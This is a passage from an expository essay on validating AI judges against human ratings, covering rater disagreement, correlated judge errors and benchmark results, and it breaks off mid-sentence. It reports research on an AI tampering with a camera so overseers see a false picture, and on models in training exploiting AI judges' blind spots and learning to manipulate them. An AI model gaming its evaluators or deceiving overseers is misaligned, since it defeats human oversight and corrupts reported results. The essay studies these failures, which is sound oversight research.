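**Training on the rating distribution.** The simplest method replaces the majority label with the share of raters who gave each answer. During training, the model predicts a probability p that the tweet is hateful, and the developer adjusts the model to reduce a penalty called cross-entropy:

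loss = −(share who said "hateful") × ln(p) − (share who said "not hateful") × ln(1 − p)

| Predicted probability of "hateful" | Loss with the majority label | Loss with the rating distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 1.03 |
| 33% | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Training on the majority label pushes the prediction toward zero, while training on the distribution pushes it toward one third, where the loss is lowest. But we can't tell from a model trained on the distribution whether the same two people object every time.

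Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran published a model in 2022 that predicts each rater's label separately. A shared part of the network converts the text into a list of numbers, and a small output layer for each rater turns that list into a prediction of their label. Training compares each prediction with the rater's actual label and skips raters who didn't label the item.

For the tweet, the six outputs might be 10%, 20%, 10%, 80%, 70% and 30%. The average is 37%, close to the real share, and the developer can also see that the fourth and fifth raters are the most likely to object. A separate output layer for each person becomes impractical when hundreds of crowdworkers label a few items each. Newer models therefore represent each rater as a list of numbers too, and one network predicts that rater's answer from the text and the list. According to Xu and Jurgens, the most successful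 methods allow for differences between raters while also learning from what the raters have in common.

Gordon, Lam and colleagues introduced **jury learning** in 2022. A model predicts each rater's vote from the text and from the rater's past labels and demographic traits. The user chooses the make-up of a jury, and its members' predicted votes decide the outcome.

Suppose a larger dataset led the model to predict that 60% of Muslim immigrants and 10% of other people would call the tweet hateful. A jury of 12 with six members from each group would cast 4.2 votes for "hateful" on average, so the tweet would pass. A jury of 12 Muslim immigrants would cast 7.2 on average, so the tweet would fail. The model's predictions are the same in both cases, so the verdict depends on whom the user puts on the jury.

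Critics of perspectivism can fairly point out that a moderator has to either remove the tweet or leave it up. Rating distributions and rater-level predictions don't settle which to do. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* acknowledges that most models give a single output and that researchers have few ways to assess it except by comparing it with a pooled label. Jury learning does give a single answer, and the user has to specify whose votes produce it. With a majority label, whoever recruited the raters has already made that choice, often unintentionally.

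Stating which jury was chosen doesn't make it a good choice. A company could try different juries until one approved the content it wanted to keep. Not every view deserves a place on the jury, either. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* points out that people without medical training shouldn't label medical questions, whereas every member of a community has a stake in its rules. Researchers also have to decide which answers to rule out, since a painting of a bird could reasonably be labeled "bird" or "painting", but not "cat".

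Hate speech has no such easy boundary. Xu and Jurgens find that most fairness tests of these models report gaps between groups without a standard for what result would be fair. Keeping everyone's labels lets people use them as evidence when they argue about what is fair, but they still need a moral or political reason to prefer one jury to another.

### The Learning with Disagreements competitions

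Since 2021, a series of competitions called Learning with Disagreements has tested how well models can predict human disagreement. More than 100 research groups downloaded the first edition's six datasets of texts and images, but very few entered. Leonardelli and colleagues ran the second edition in 2023, and 30 teams entered. Its four datasets covered hateful, sexist, abusive and offensive language.

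The main score was cross-entropy, where lower is better. The largest dataset contained 10,753 tweets, many of which its creators had chosen because they expected raters to disagree. The three best systems scored 0.472. A perfect forecast would have scored about 0.34, judging by how often the raters split 4 to 1 or 3 to 2. Almost every system beat the organisers' baseline, but that baseline was weak because it always predicted the most common label with complete confidence, which cross-entropy penalises severely.

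The organisers also reduced the best systems' predictions to single labels and compared them with the majority label. On the most evenly divided items, the systems' labels disagreed with the majority 46% of the time. That is almost as bad as tossing a coin, but a second panel of people would often reverse the majority on these items too.

Keeping raters separate didn't guarantee a good result. One team that gave each rater a separate output layer came 20th overall, and another did worse than the baseline on the only dataset it entered. The two best systems were trained on rating distributions, but so were some of the worst.

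*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on the third edition, in which 15 teams submitted predictions. Teams could predict the distribution of ratings for each item, each rater's answer, or both. The table shows the results for predicting individual raters' answers. For sarcasm and paraphrases, which had graded scales, the error is the average distance between the prediction and the rater's answer, as a percentage of the scale.

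| Task | Raters in the dataset | Best system's error | Error when always giving the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony, in nine languages | 506 | 28.9% | 31.6% |
| Sarcasm | 872 | 15.6% | 23.9% |
| Whether two questions mean the same | 4 | 8.0% | 36.2% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 4 | 12.4% | 34.5% |

The results look excellent on the two small datasets, but the same four people labelled nearly everything in them. The leading systems also used those people's written explanations of their answers, which a developer would rarely have. On irony, only the winning team did significantly better than always giving the most common answer, and its lead was under three percentage points.

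The best system's predictions of the rating distribution for irony were off by about 21 points, and the baseline's by about 26. Most items had only about five raters, which limits how good any score can be. If 30% of a large pool found a reply ironic, a perfect forecast of that share would still differ from the share among five random raters by 17 points on average. This unavoidable error is smaller for replies that nearly everyone reads the same way, but a dataset with so few raters per item can't clearly separate a good forecast from an excellent one.

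The three teams that ranked highest for predicting distributions all built them from predictions for individual raters. This is some evidence that modelling individual raters helps even when the user only needs the overall distribution.

### Can language models predict who will disagree?

The winning team in the 2025 competition gave a language model as many of a rater's earlier labels as would fit in the prompt, then asked how that person would label a new item. These examples greatly improved its predictions, while demographic details made almost no difference. Another team, which trained a smaller model, did benefit from knowing raters' nationality and ethnicity. Every rater in the test also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't test whether any system can predict the labels of new raters. The rater details that Orlikowski and colleagues tried didn't help predict new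 raters' labels.

Asking a model to reason before it predicts how people will disagree has had mixed results. Xu and Jurgens report that Ni and colleagues (2026) found that simple step-by-step reasoning improved predictions in models trained on human feedback. Chen and colleagues (2026) found that long reasoning mainly determines the model's answer and does much less to bring its predicted split closer to the human one. This makes sense if the reasoning leads toward one answer, since predicting disagreement requires considering several.

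One team's results in the 2025 competition fit that explanation. Averaging several of a model's predictions or taking a vote among them reliably helped, but selecting the best one, a method that works well in mathematics, did not.

Some researchers try to produce disagreement by assigning a model a series of personas, such as a Muslim immigrant or a white British woman. Sarumi, Welch and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum*, using Llama 2 13B, a model from 2023, on the Brexit tweets and a set of conversations in which people sometimes abused chatbots.

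The personas agreed with each other about the tweets much more than the human raters did. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.35 among the six human raters and between 0.58 and 0.81 among six individual personas, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed. The personas' answers also differed from the human labels, but the prompt may partly explain this. In the published example, the researchers asked whether a tweet expressed hate toward Brexit, while the human raters had looked for hate speech against immigrants and Muslims.

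On the conversations, seven of the eight human raters gave answers most like those of a single persona, a white British woman called Olivia. The eighth rater's answers were closest to those of another persona who was a white British woman, and the other six personas weren't the closest match for anyone. A current model might well produce more variety, but the newer models that Occhipinti and colleagues tested also tended to exaggerate group differences when given a demographic identity. For now, there is better evidence for predicting what a particular person will object to from that person's earlier labels than from a model given a description of the person.

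## What oversight needs that consensus does not measure

Perspectivists mostly focus on items with several defensible answers, but oversight often involves items with one right answer that most raters miss, such as whether a chatbot's reply contains a dangerous drug dose.

### Hazards that most raters miss

Suppose a long reply gives a wrong dose halfway through, and each rater has a 30% chance of noticing the error. If five raters read the reply independently, at least one notices the error 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵), but a majority notices it only 16% of the time.

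The vote hides the hazard just as it hides a minority opinion, but these raters agree on what is dangerous. Anyone who missed the dose would presumably change their label if a colleague pointed it out.

Suppose 50 replies in 10,000 contain a hazard like this, and raters never flag a harmless reply. A majority of raters would flag about eight of the 50.

| Judge | Agreement with the majority | Kappa | Hazards caught |
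|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 99.92% | 0 | 0 of 50 |
| Copies the majority | 100% | 1 | 8 of 50 |
| Flags every hazard | 99.58% | 0.27 | 50 of 50 |

The judge that flags nothing has higher raw agreement than the judge that catches every hazard. Its failure is visible in its kappa, but the judge that misses 42 hazards still has a much higher kappa than the one that misses none.

A small test would probably not reveal any of this. A random sample of 200 replies contains one hazard on average, and in about 85% of such samples the majority flags no replies. The silent judge then agrees with the majority on every reply, and kappa can't be calculated because both gave every reply the same label.

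Acting on any single flag would catch more hazards but require many more reviews. If each rater wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies, at least one of five raters flags 23% of them, while a majority flags only about 0.1%. Reviewing every reply that anyone flagged would mean about 2,290 reviews instead of 20 and would find about 42 hazards instead of eight, which is nearly 70 extra reviews for each extra hazard. Those reviews are worth doing if the hazard is a lethal dose but not if it is a clumsy sentence, and an agreement score does not measure that difference.

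A dominant label can greatly inflate the agreement rates of AI safety judges. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six AI judges assess chatbot replies. One set of replies responded to requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about individuals. The judges' verdicts on whether the English replies in this set were safe matched 74% of the time, but alpha was −0.04, slightly worse than chance. One judge, Command-A, nearly always gave the same safety verdict, so its verdicts on different language versions of a reply matched 98.7% of the time, with an alpha of only 0.09.

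The judges did much better on requests involving violence, self-harm or crime, where their alpha on safety was 0.60 in English. Their results on a test made up of such requests would be weak evidence of how well they assess financial advice.

Alpha can be very low when one label dominates, even if judges make few mistakes, so Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting it with raw agreement. They compared each judge only with other judges and with itself, so the comparisons don't show which judges were right. But when they read one judge's verdicts closely, they found that it often failed to flag missing warnings. In one case, it labeled the Hindi translation of a reply unsafe for lacking a warning but labeled the English original safe.

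### When discussion overturns the vote

Researchers have directly measured what a majority vote misses in grading diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Doctors grade its severity from photographs on a five-level scale. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) had three retina specialists grade 1,813 images independently. The specialists then discussed every image they had disagreed on until they agreed on a grade.

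By the final grades, 210 images showed moderate or worse disease. The majority vote before the discussion missed 25 of them (11.9%) and graded 22 of those as showing no disease. It made the opposite mistake on only ten images. Individual specialists found 74% to 82% of the 210 cases, so voting improved detection and discussion improved it further.

The majority vote nevertheless had a weighted kappa of 0.91 with the final grades, which would pass almost any certification test. One of the specialists also reached 0.91, despite finding 82% of the cases compared with the majority's 88%. Most of the images showed healthy eyes, so missing some of the sick patients lowered kappa only slightly.

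Discussion probably worked because many of the missed signs were easy to confirm once someone pointed them out. When a second panel of three eye doctors voted on the same images, the most common reason for a wrong grade was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel. Discussion also helped the specialists recognise dust on the lens and agree on the boundaries between grades. The final grades could still be wrong, since they came from the same three people looking at the same photographs.

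The serious cases may also be the ones that raters dispute. In *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists*, three Polish specialists graded photographs from 335 screening visits. They were unanimous on 110 patients, nearly all of them healthy. They disagreed about severity in 34 of the 36 patients whose final grade was worse than mild. The specialists had not been trained in grading, so a trained panel would probably agree more. But a researcher who tested a judge only on undisputed patients would have left out those 34, who were among the patients who most needed to be found. Human-Ceiling Agreement carries a similar risk when it gives disputed items little or no weight.

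Panels that discuss every disagreement are expensive, and many evaluations don't use them. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* examined 167 datasets used to test AI systems that analyse eye images. Of these datasets, 17% were labelled by one grader, 26% by two, and 25% by three or more. The number of graders was not specified for the rest.

Researchers can also identify some wrong majorities without a discussion. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and how they thought others would answer. Most people wrongly said yes and expected nearly everyone to agree. Those who knew that the capital is Harrisburg said no, but many of them expected to be outnumbered. As a result, "no" got more votes than people had predicted. They propose choosing the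 answer that is more popular than predicted, which here is the correct one.

The reasoning behind the rule compares two possible worlds. Suppose 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90% would if it were. The majority says yes in both worlds, so the majority answer doesn't show which world is the real one. People who aren't sure which world they live in predict a share of yes answers somewhere in between, perhaps 75%. If the actual share turns out to be 60%, it is below the prediction, which points to Philadelphia not being the capital.

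Across 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction ranged from 48% on state capitals to 14% on general knowledge.

The art questions resemble the hazard example. When a work was worth $100,000, an individual art professional had a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals priced it that high only 10% of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare and leaned toward a low price. A vote counts that shared knowledge once for every voter. Safety raters who know that most replies are harmless could make the same mistake.

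Prelec said in MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds* that "people who expect to be in the minority deserve some extra attention". But the method works only if some raters know the right answer and their predictions about others are informative. The economist Aurelien Baillon pointed out that if people have no idea how others will vote and guess an even split, the method returns the majority's answer. It gets its information from the gap between predicted and actual votes. An AI judge that predicted every vote perfectly would leave no gap, so its predictions could never reveal that a majority was wrong.

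### True answers and expected answers

A judge can agree with people because it has worked out the right answer or because it has worked out what people will say. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, Alignment Research Center, 2021) explores this distinction with the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. The system might let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the picture still looks fine. To predict what the camera will show, the system must in some sense have registered the tampering.

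The natural remedy is to train part of the system to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using examples where people are sure of the answer. According to Christiano and colleagues, this training could produce a "direct translator", which answers from the system's internal information about the vault, or a "human simulator", which predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer.

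A truthful judge and a simulator of human judgement give the same answers wherever people are right, so an agreement score can separate them only where people are wrong, and there it favours the simulator. If people mislabel 30 of 1,000 test items, a perfectly truthful judge scores 97% and a perfect simulator scores 100%. Training on the labels also favours the simulator, because it rewards copying the mistakes. Christiano and colleagues worry even about labels with no mistakes, since a simulator could pass every test and then fail on a case too complicated for people to follow.

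The argument shows that this failure is possible, but not how likely it is. Its method is to look for any plausible situation in which a training strategy would fail, and it concerns systems that know things their overseers can't see. Today's AI judges may well report partly what is true and partly what people would accept. The difference matters for doses, computer code and arithmetic, where people can all be wrong together, but hardly matters for social norms, where what people accept is the fact that the judge has to report.

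Errors in consensus labels make improvements in agreement harder to interpret. If a developer tunes a judge on these labels and its kappa rises from 0.6 to 0.7, the judge may be making fewer mistakes, or it may have learned to repeat the raters' mistakes. To tell which, the developer needs to test the judge on items whose true answers have been established in some other way.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

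Developers sometimes have several AI judges vote, hoping that one judge will catch what another misses. How much this helps depends on how often the judges make the same mistakes.

Suppose each of n judges makes errors with variance v, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of c. The variance of their average error is:

(1/n²) × (n × v + n(n − 1) × c × v) = v × (1 + (n − 1)c) / n

With m independent judges, the variance would be v/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth, called its effective number of votes:

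m = n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

| Judges on the panel | Effective votes if c = 0.1 | Effective votes if c = 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 2.5 |

The effective number of judges can't exceed 1/c, where c is the correlation between the judges' errors, no matter how many judges the developer adds. If c is 0.39, which is within the range of error correlations between models in the American social norms study, the limit is about 2.6 judges.

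The 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 MNLI sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority human label. By that definition, the panel amounted to 2.18 effective votes. The panel's majority verdict matched the human majority on 72.0% of pairs, and the best single judge matched it on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel.

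Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they looked. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and on 9.1% of those their answer differed from the human majority's. If the judges' errors had been independent, this would have happened about 0.02% of the time.

Choosing judges from different companies barely helped. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most correlated errors of any pair, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

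Some of these "errors" may not be mistakes, but ambiguous items can't explain most of the overlap. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagreed, and when all nine models reject a narrow human majority, the models may have the better reading. But the panel was equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, and to 1.99 on a separate test of chatbot answers with fixed correct labels.

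People did better on this measure, with an estimated 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes for a panel of ten. Kohli simulated that figure by drawing labels at random from the pooled human answers, so it doesn't describe any real panel. Effective votes also measure independence, not accuracy, so ten people who labelled everything by tossing coins would count as ten effective votes.

Shared errors are a particular problem when the judge resembles the model it is checking. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models' mistakes overlap, subtracting the overlap that the models' accuracy would produce by chance, much as kappa does. Nine judges then marked 39 models' answers to difficult exam questions without seeing the correct answers.

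Every judge gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like its own. Among equally accurate models, the correlation between similarity and marks was still 0.35 to 0.65. For example, one judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was ten percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

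A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it grades will mark the wrong answer as correct. A judge from a different company may still share those mistakes, so it isn't necessarily an independent check. Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. This evidence is correlational, and the models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may follow a different pattern.

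Agreement among AI judges can be high even when they agree poorly with people. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 analyse 22 free-speech cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three law students and three AI judges compared the analyses with the court's own and rated how thorough each step was. Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.41 among the AI judges and 0.09 among the students. But each AI judge's ratings correlated with the students' average at only 0.16 to 0.33. Raina and colleagues conclude that the AI judges are consistent with a pattern that models share, not with human judgment.

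That conclusion may be right, but the numbers are weaker evidence for it than they appear. The students' alpha was low largely because they gave nearly everything a 4 or a 5, and 87% of their ratings were within a point of each other. An average of three such ratings is mostly noise. If two students' ratings correlate at about 0.09, a fourth student's ratings would correlate with the average of the three at about 0.14. Even a perfect judge's correlation with that average would be only about 0.48. By this rough calculation, all three judges tracked the students' average at least as well as another student would have.

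The judges' agreement with each other still shows that they responded to something the students' average hardly reflects. They may have noticed real differences that the students missed, or they may share a bias. The judges agreed more than the students on some criteria, but not on how concise the analyses were, where alpha was 0.08 among the judges and 0.11 among the students.

### What training does to a judge's blind spots

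A certification test usually measures a judge on a fixed sample of outputs. If a developer then uses the judge to train a model, the outputs change.

Suppose a judge catches every kind of bad reply except one, and that kind makes up 2% of bad replies when the developer tests it. The judge catches 98% of bad replies and passes easily. During training, a model gets no reward for the kinds of bad reply that the judge catches, and full reward for the kind it misses. If that kind grows to half of all bad replies, the same judge catches only 50%.

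Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, observed this with school mathematics problems that have known answers. A judge that couldn't see those answers rewarded small Qwen2.5 models for solutions it considered correct. The table shows results for the smallest model, which solved 33% of the test problems before this training. The second column is the chance that the judge scored a right answer above a wrong one.

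| Judge | Right answer scored higher, before training | Wrong answers accepted, before training | Wrong answers accepted, late in training | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 74% | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 84% | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89% | 16% | 47% | 33% |

The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge went from accepting 57% of all test answers to accepting 91%, while the share of all test answers that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. A developer who watched only the judge's verdicts would have mistaken this decline for a large improvement.

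Many of the wrong answers that the judges accepted were fluent and nearly right. In one, a model correctly calculated that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The strongest judge in the table accepted this answer.

Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones in the test before training generally accepted fewer wrong answers afterwards. But the Llama judge and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had nearly identical scores on that test, and after training they accepted 76% and 86% of wrong answers. Even the best judge accepted one wrong answer in six before training and nearly half afterwards.

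The judges account for only some of the results in the last column. When Wang rewarded the smallest model for correct answers instead, it still solved only 32% of the problems at the end of the run, so its failure to improve wasn't specific to the judges. That result doesn't explain the falls to 25% and 9%. A larger model improved by about five percentage points when rewarded for correct answers, but showed no clear improvement under any of the judges. All these models are tiny by current standards, and larger judges may be harder to fool.

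Adding a second AI judge to monitor training may not solve the problem. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained judges to imitate a stronger reference judge, and several agreed with it at an alpha of 0.85 or more on a fixed sample. When judges that answered without reasoning supplied the reward, their scores for the trained models rose to nearly the maximum while the reference judge's scores eventually fell, which at least revealed that something was wrong.

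When the training judges had learned to reason like the reference judge, both sets of scores rose. But when Liu and colleagues read the outputs of the models trained this way, they found that the best-scoring model had learned to manipulate judges instead of doing what users asked. The same outputs also earned high scores from GPT-4.1 on a separate benchmark, so the model was exploiting a weakness that several judges shared.

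Tuning the judge can cause a milder version of this problem. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge whose developers adjusted its prompt until it matched human labels on 80% of 15 software directories. On the full set of 54, the same prompt matched only 51.9%. Nobody was trying to fool the judge, but its developers had fitted it to a small sample, so its agreement on that sample overstated how well it would do elsewhere.

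### Human overseers and a fair comparison

Defenders of AI judges can reply that human overseers have most of these faults too. The retina specialists missed up to a quarter of the serious cases when working alone, and the art professionals shared a bias that voting made worse. Goel and colleagues cite evidence that human recruiters prefer candidates whose skills resemble their own. A model trained on people's approval can also learn what people overlook. If a company's alternative to an AI judge is one tired reviewer or none, showing that the judge is imperfect does little to show that the company shouldn't use it.

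This is a good reply to anyone who holds AI judges to a standard that people don't meet, but the two kinds of overseer still differ. A human reviewer's blind spot affects the replies that person reads, and a colleague may not share it. A single AI judge may issue every verdict (about 82,000 in *Eudaimonia*), and a model in training can try thousands of answers on it. On the other hand, an AI judge is much cheaper to test on thousands of known hazards than a person is, and it doesn't get tired.

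A fair comparison would score people and AI judges against the same answers, supplied by neither. It would report missed hazards and false alarms separately, on a sample with enough hazards to measure both. It would also compare whole procedures. If people investigate whenever any of five reviewers objects, the judge should be compared with that procedure, not with the reviewers' majority label. If the judge will supply rewards for training, the comparison should include outputs from models trained against it.

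Krause and colleagues came close to this with an image classifier, which differs from a language model but raises the same question. They used the grades that the retina specialists had agreed on to score both the classifier and three ophthalmologists who had not helped set those grades.

| Grader | Weighted kappa | Cases missed, of 210 | False alarms, of about 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.84 | 6 | 123 |
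| Best ophthalmologist by kappa | 0.84 | 52 | 14 |
| Majority of three ophthalmologists | 0.87 | 34 | 31 |

The classifier and the best ophthalmologist have the same kappa, but the ophthalmologist missed almost nine times as many cases and the classifier raised almost nine times as many false alarms. The majority vote has the highest kappa, but a screening clinic might well prefer the classifier, because a false alarm leads to a second examination, while a missed case can make a patient lose their sight.

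The classifier's developers had deliberately set it to be cautious, but nobody had asked the ophthalmologists to be, so the table doesn't show that the classifier can detect more than they can. When Krause and colleagues varied its cutoff and compared it with the doctors at similar false-alarm rates, it was roughly as good as an individual specialist.

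## Ways to test a judge without discarding disagreement

Krause and colleagues could score doctors and a classifier against the same answers because the retina specialists eventually agreed on a grade. People may never agree on whether a reply is offensive, however long they discuss it, but researchers can still test a judge on such replies if they keep the individual ratings.

### Two judges with the same top answer

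Suppose 60% of raters call a reply harmless and 40% call it harmful. Two judges each rate the reply many times. One calls it harmless every time, and the other calls it harmless 60% of the time. Each judge's most common answer is "harmless", so both match the majority label and get full marks.

Comparing rating distributions separates the two. The squared distance takes the difference between the judge's share and the raters' share for each answer, squares it and adds up the results:

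judge reporting 100/0: (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.4)² = 0.32

judge reporting 60/40: (0.6 − 0.6)² + (0.4 − 0.4)² = 0

Elangovan and colleagues proposed a different measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence. It builds on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two distributions P and Q is the sum of P × log₂(P/Q) over all the answers. If P is the raters' distribution, Q is the judge's and M is the average of the two, then:

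Jensen–Shannon divergence = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. For the judge reporting 100/0, M is 80/20 and the divergence is 0.24. The plain KL divergence between the raters and this judge is infinite, because the judge gives no probability to an answer that 40% of people chose.

Both measures need several ratings per item, and the judge has to run repeatedly or state probabilities. With only five raters, chance adds an average of 0.096 to the squared distance on an item where people split 60/40. This amount is the same for every judge, so squared distance can still rank judges fairly with a few raters per item if there are enough items. With Jensen–Shannon divergence, the amount chance adds depends on the judge. If each item has one rating, a judge gets its best expected score on a 60/40 item by reporting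 about 66/34, so the measure slightly favours overconfident judges.

A judge should try to match the distribution of human ratings when people can reasonably differ and it matters how many hold each view, as when a moderator wants to know what share of users would find a reply offensive. Matching the distribution is the wrong goal when a reply contains a dangerous drug dose that only 30% of raters notice. A judge that predicted the 30/70 split would have a squared distance of 0 from the human ratings, while a judge that correctly called the reply harmful every time would have a distance of 0.98. Squared distance also can't show whether the same people object each time. Finding that out requires the rater-level models that perspectivists use.

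### Asking for every reasonable answer

A rating distribution can still mislead, because one rater may find two answers reasonable. For example, a rater who doesn't know who sent an insult may be unable to tell whether it is abuse or banter between friends. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy. It arises when an item lacks context or when the instructions don't fully define a property such as toxicity.

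Most rating tasks use forced choice, where raters must pick one answer. Guerdan and colleagues propose asking instead for a response set, which is every answer the rater considers reasonable. In this invented example, half of the raters who would accept either answer pick "toxic" when forced to choose, while judge A always picks "not toxic" in such cases.

| | Accepts only "toxic" | Accepts either | Accepts only "not toxic" | Picks "toxic" under forced choice | Accepts "toxic" in total |
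|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 20% | 30% | 50% | 35% | 50% |
| Judge A | 20% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| Judge B | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% | 35% |

Judge A accepts the same answers as the raters and differs only in how it breaks ties, yet under forced choice it looks too lenient and judge B looks perfect. If a company removes any reply that at least 40% of people could reasonably call toxic, judge A makes the same decision as the raters, while judge B leaves the reply up.

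Collecting more forced choices wouldn't reveal this. Guerdan and colleagues prove that researchers can work out response sets from forced choices only if the task has a separate option for every possible response set. For a yes-or-no question, that means adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. Otherwise, infinitely many combinations of response sets fit the same forced choices.

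Their experiments covered eight commercial models and 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. They ran each model ten times per item in both formats and found that the models broke ties very differently. For example, when judging whether summaries were fluent, one model would also have accepted the positive answer in about 10% of the cases where it gave a negative one, and another model in 53%.

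They then asked how much worse a judge researchers would choose if they relied on forced-choice agreement. On toxicity, forced choice ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first and Mistral Small seventh of the eight judges. When measured against response sets, Mistral Small was the best, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's decisions about which outputs to filter were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral Small's were. This was among the worst cases. On SNLI, choosing by Cohen's kappa gave the best judge for estimating how common a label is.

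The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues constructed the human response sets in these experiments by assuming that people break ties at various rates within the range measured for the models. The 30% therefore shows how large the damage could be, not how large it usually is. But the choice of judge sometimes went wrong even when they assumed that people never accept a second answer. On fluency, one forced-choice measure based on KL divergence picked a judge whose estimate of the share of fluent summaries was 28 percentage points further off than the best judge's.

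The remedy may require little extra data. The best measure in the experiments was the squared distance between the shares of people and judge runs that accept each answer. Collecting both forced choices and response sets on only 100 items, to estimate how people break ties, worked almost as well as having response sets for every item. If only forced choices are available, Guerdan and colleagues recommend KL divergence with the human distribution first, which heavily penalises a judge for ruling out answers that people give. This did nearly as well as using response sets, as long as they assumed that people who gave a negative answer would also have accepted the positive one no more than about 20% to 30% of the time.

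Response sets take raters more effort, and the method works only for questions with a fixed list of answers, not for scores from 1 to 100. It also misses hazards that raters overlook, since a rater who didn't notice the wrong dose won't list "harmful" as a reasonable answer.

### How many people is the judge worth?

Rater equivalence, which Resnick and colleagues first called survey equivalence, expresses a judge's performance as a number of human raters. A manager deciding whether to replace a panel of three moderators would find that easier to use than a squared distance of 0.05. Resnick and colleagues hold out one rater per item and predict that rater's label from the labels of one, two, three or more other raters. They then plot the quality of the predictions against the number of raters to get what they call a power curve. The judge's rater equivalence is the number of raters at which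 the curve reaches the judge's own score.

How the labels are combined can change the answer a lot. If one person says "yes", using the vote share as a forecast gives 100%, which is usually overconfident. Resnick and colleagues instead base the forecast on the rest of the dataset. If the next rater said "yes" on 90% of the other items with two "yes" labels and one "no", they forecast a 90% chance of "yes" for such an item.

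They applied the method to three older systems. A classifier that detects personal attacks in Wikipedia comments performed as well as 4.2 raters, or 7.6 after they adjusted its probabilities to match observed frequencies. A classifier of news credibility performed only as well as 0.48 raters, which is like asking one person about fewer than half the items and guessing the rest from the average. Reddit's votes on images predicted which of two images a person would prefer about as well as 2.4 people did, although most images had hundreds or thousands of votes. The Reddit figure would have been 11.4 if the raters' labels had been turned into forecasts using simple vote shares, so a poor method of combining human labels can make a system look nearly five times as good.

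Showing that a judge is worth five people takes at least six ratings per item, and estimates of a judge's worth tend to be too high when they are based on few items. The Wikipedia analysis used 2,000 comments with at least ten ratings each, or at least 20,000 ratings. Because it needs so many ratings, the method suits a judge that will replace a lot of human work.

Like any score based on human labels, rater equivalence doesn't reveal mistakes that the judge shares with people. For questions with a true answer, Resnick and colleagues recommend finding that answer for at least a sample of items, as biopsies can do in cancer screening.

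### Letting the judge decline

A judge can decline to rule on some items. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a system that gives a verdict only when it is confident that people would agree. A cheap model judges first. If its confidence is too low, a stronger model takes over, and if the strongest model isn't confident either, the system gives no verdict. A developer could then send the remaining items to people, a step the paper doesn't include.

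Models tend to overstate their confidence, so the system estimates it indirectly. It shows the model a few examples of one person's past choices, asks for a verdict, and repeats this with examples from other people. When the verdicts conflict, the system assigns low confidence. On one set of chatbot comparisons, this cut the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its agreement with people from about 22 percentage points to under 10.

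To set the confidence threshold, Jung and colleagues used about 500 items with human labels. They start with a very high threshold and lower it step by step, stopping before the judge's disagreement with people could plausibly exceed the permitted rate. Suppose the permitted rate is 10% and 200 of the labelled items are above the threshold. The judge may disagree with people on at most 14 of them, or 7%, because a judge with a true rate of 10% would do that well by luck less than 10% of the time. The resulting guarantee is:

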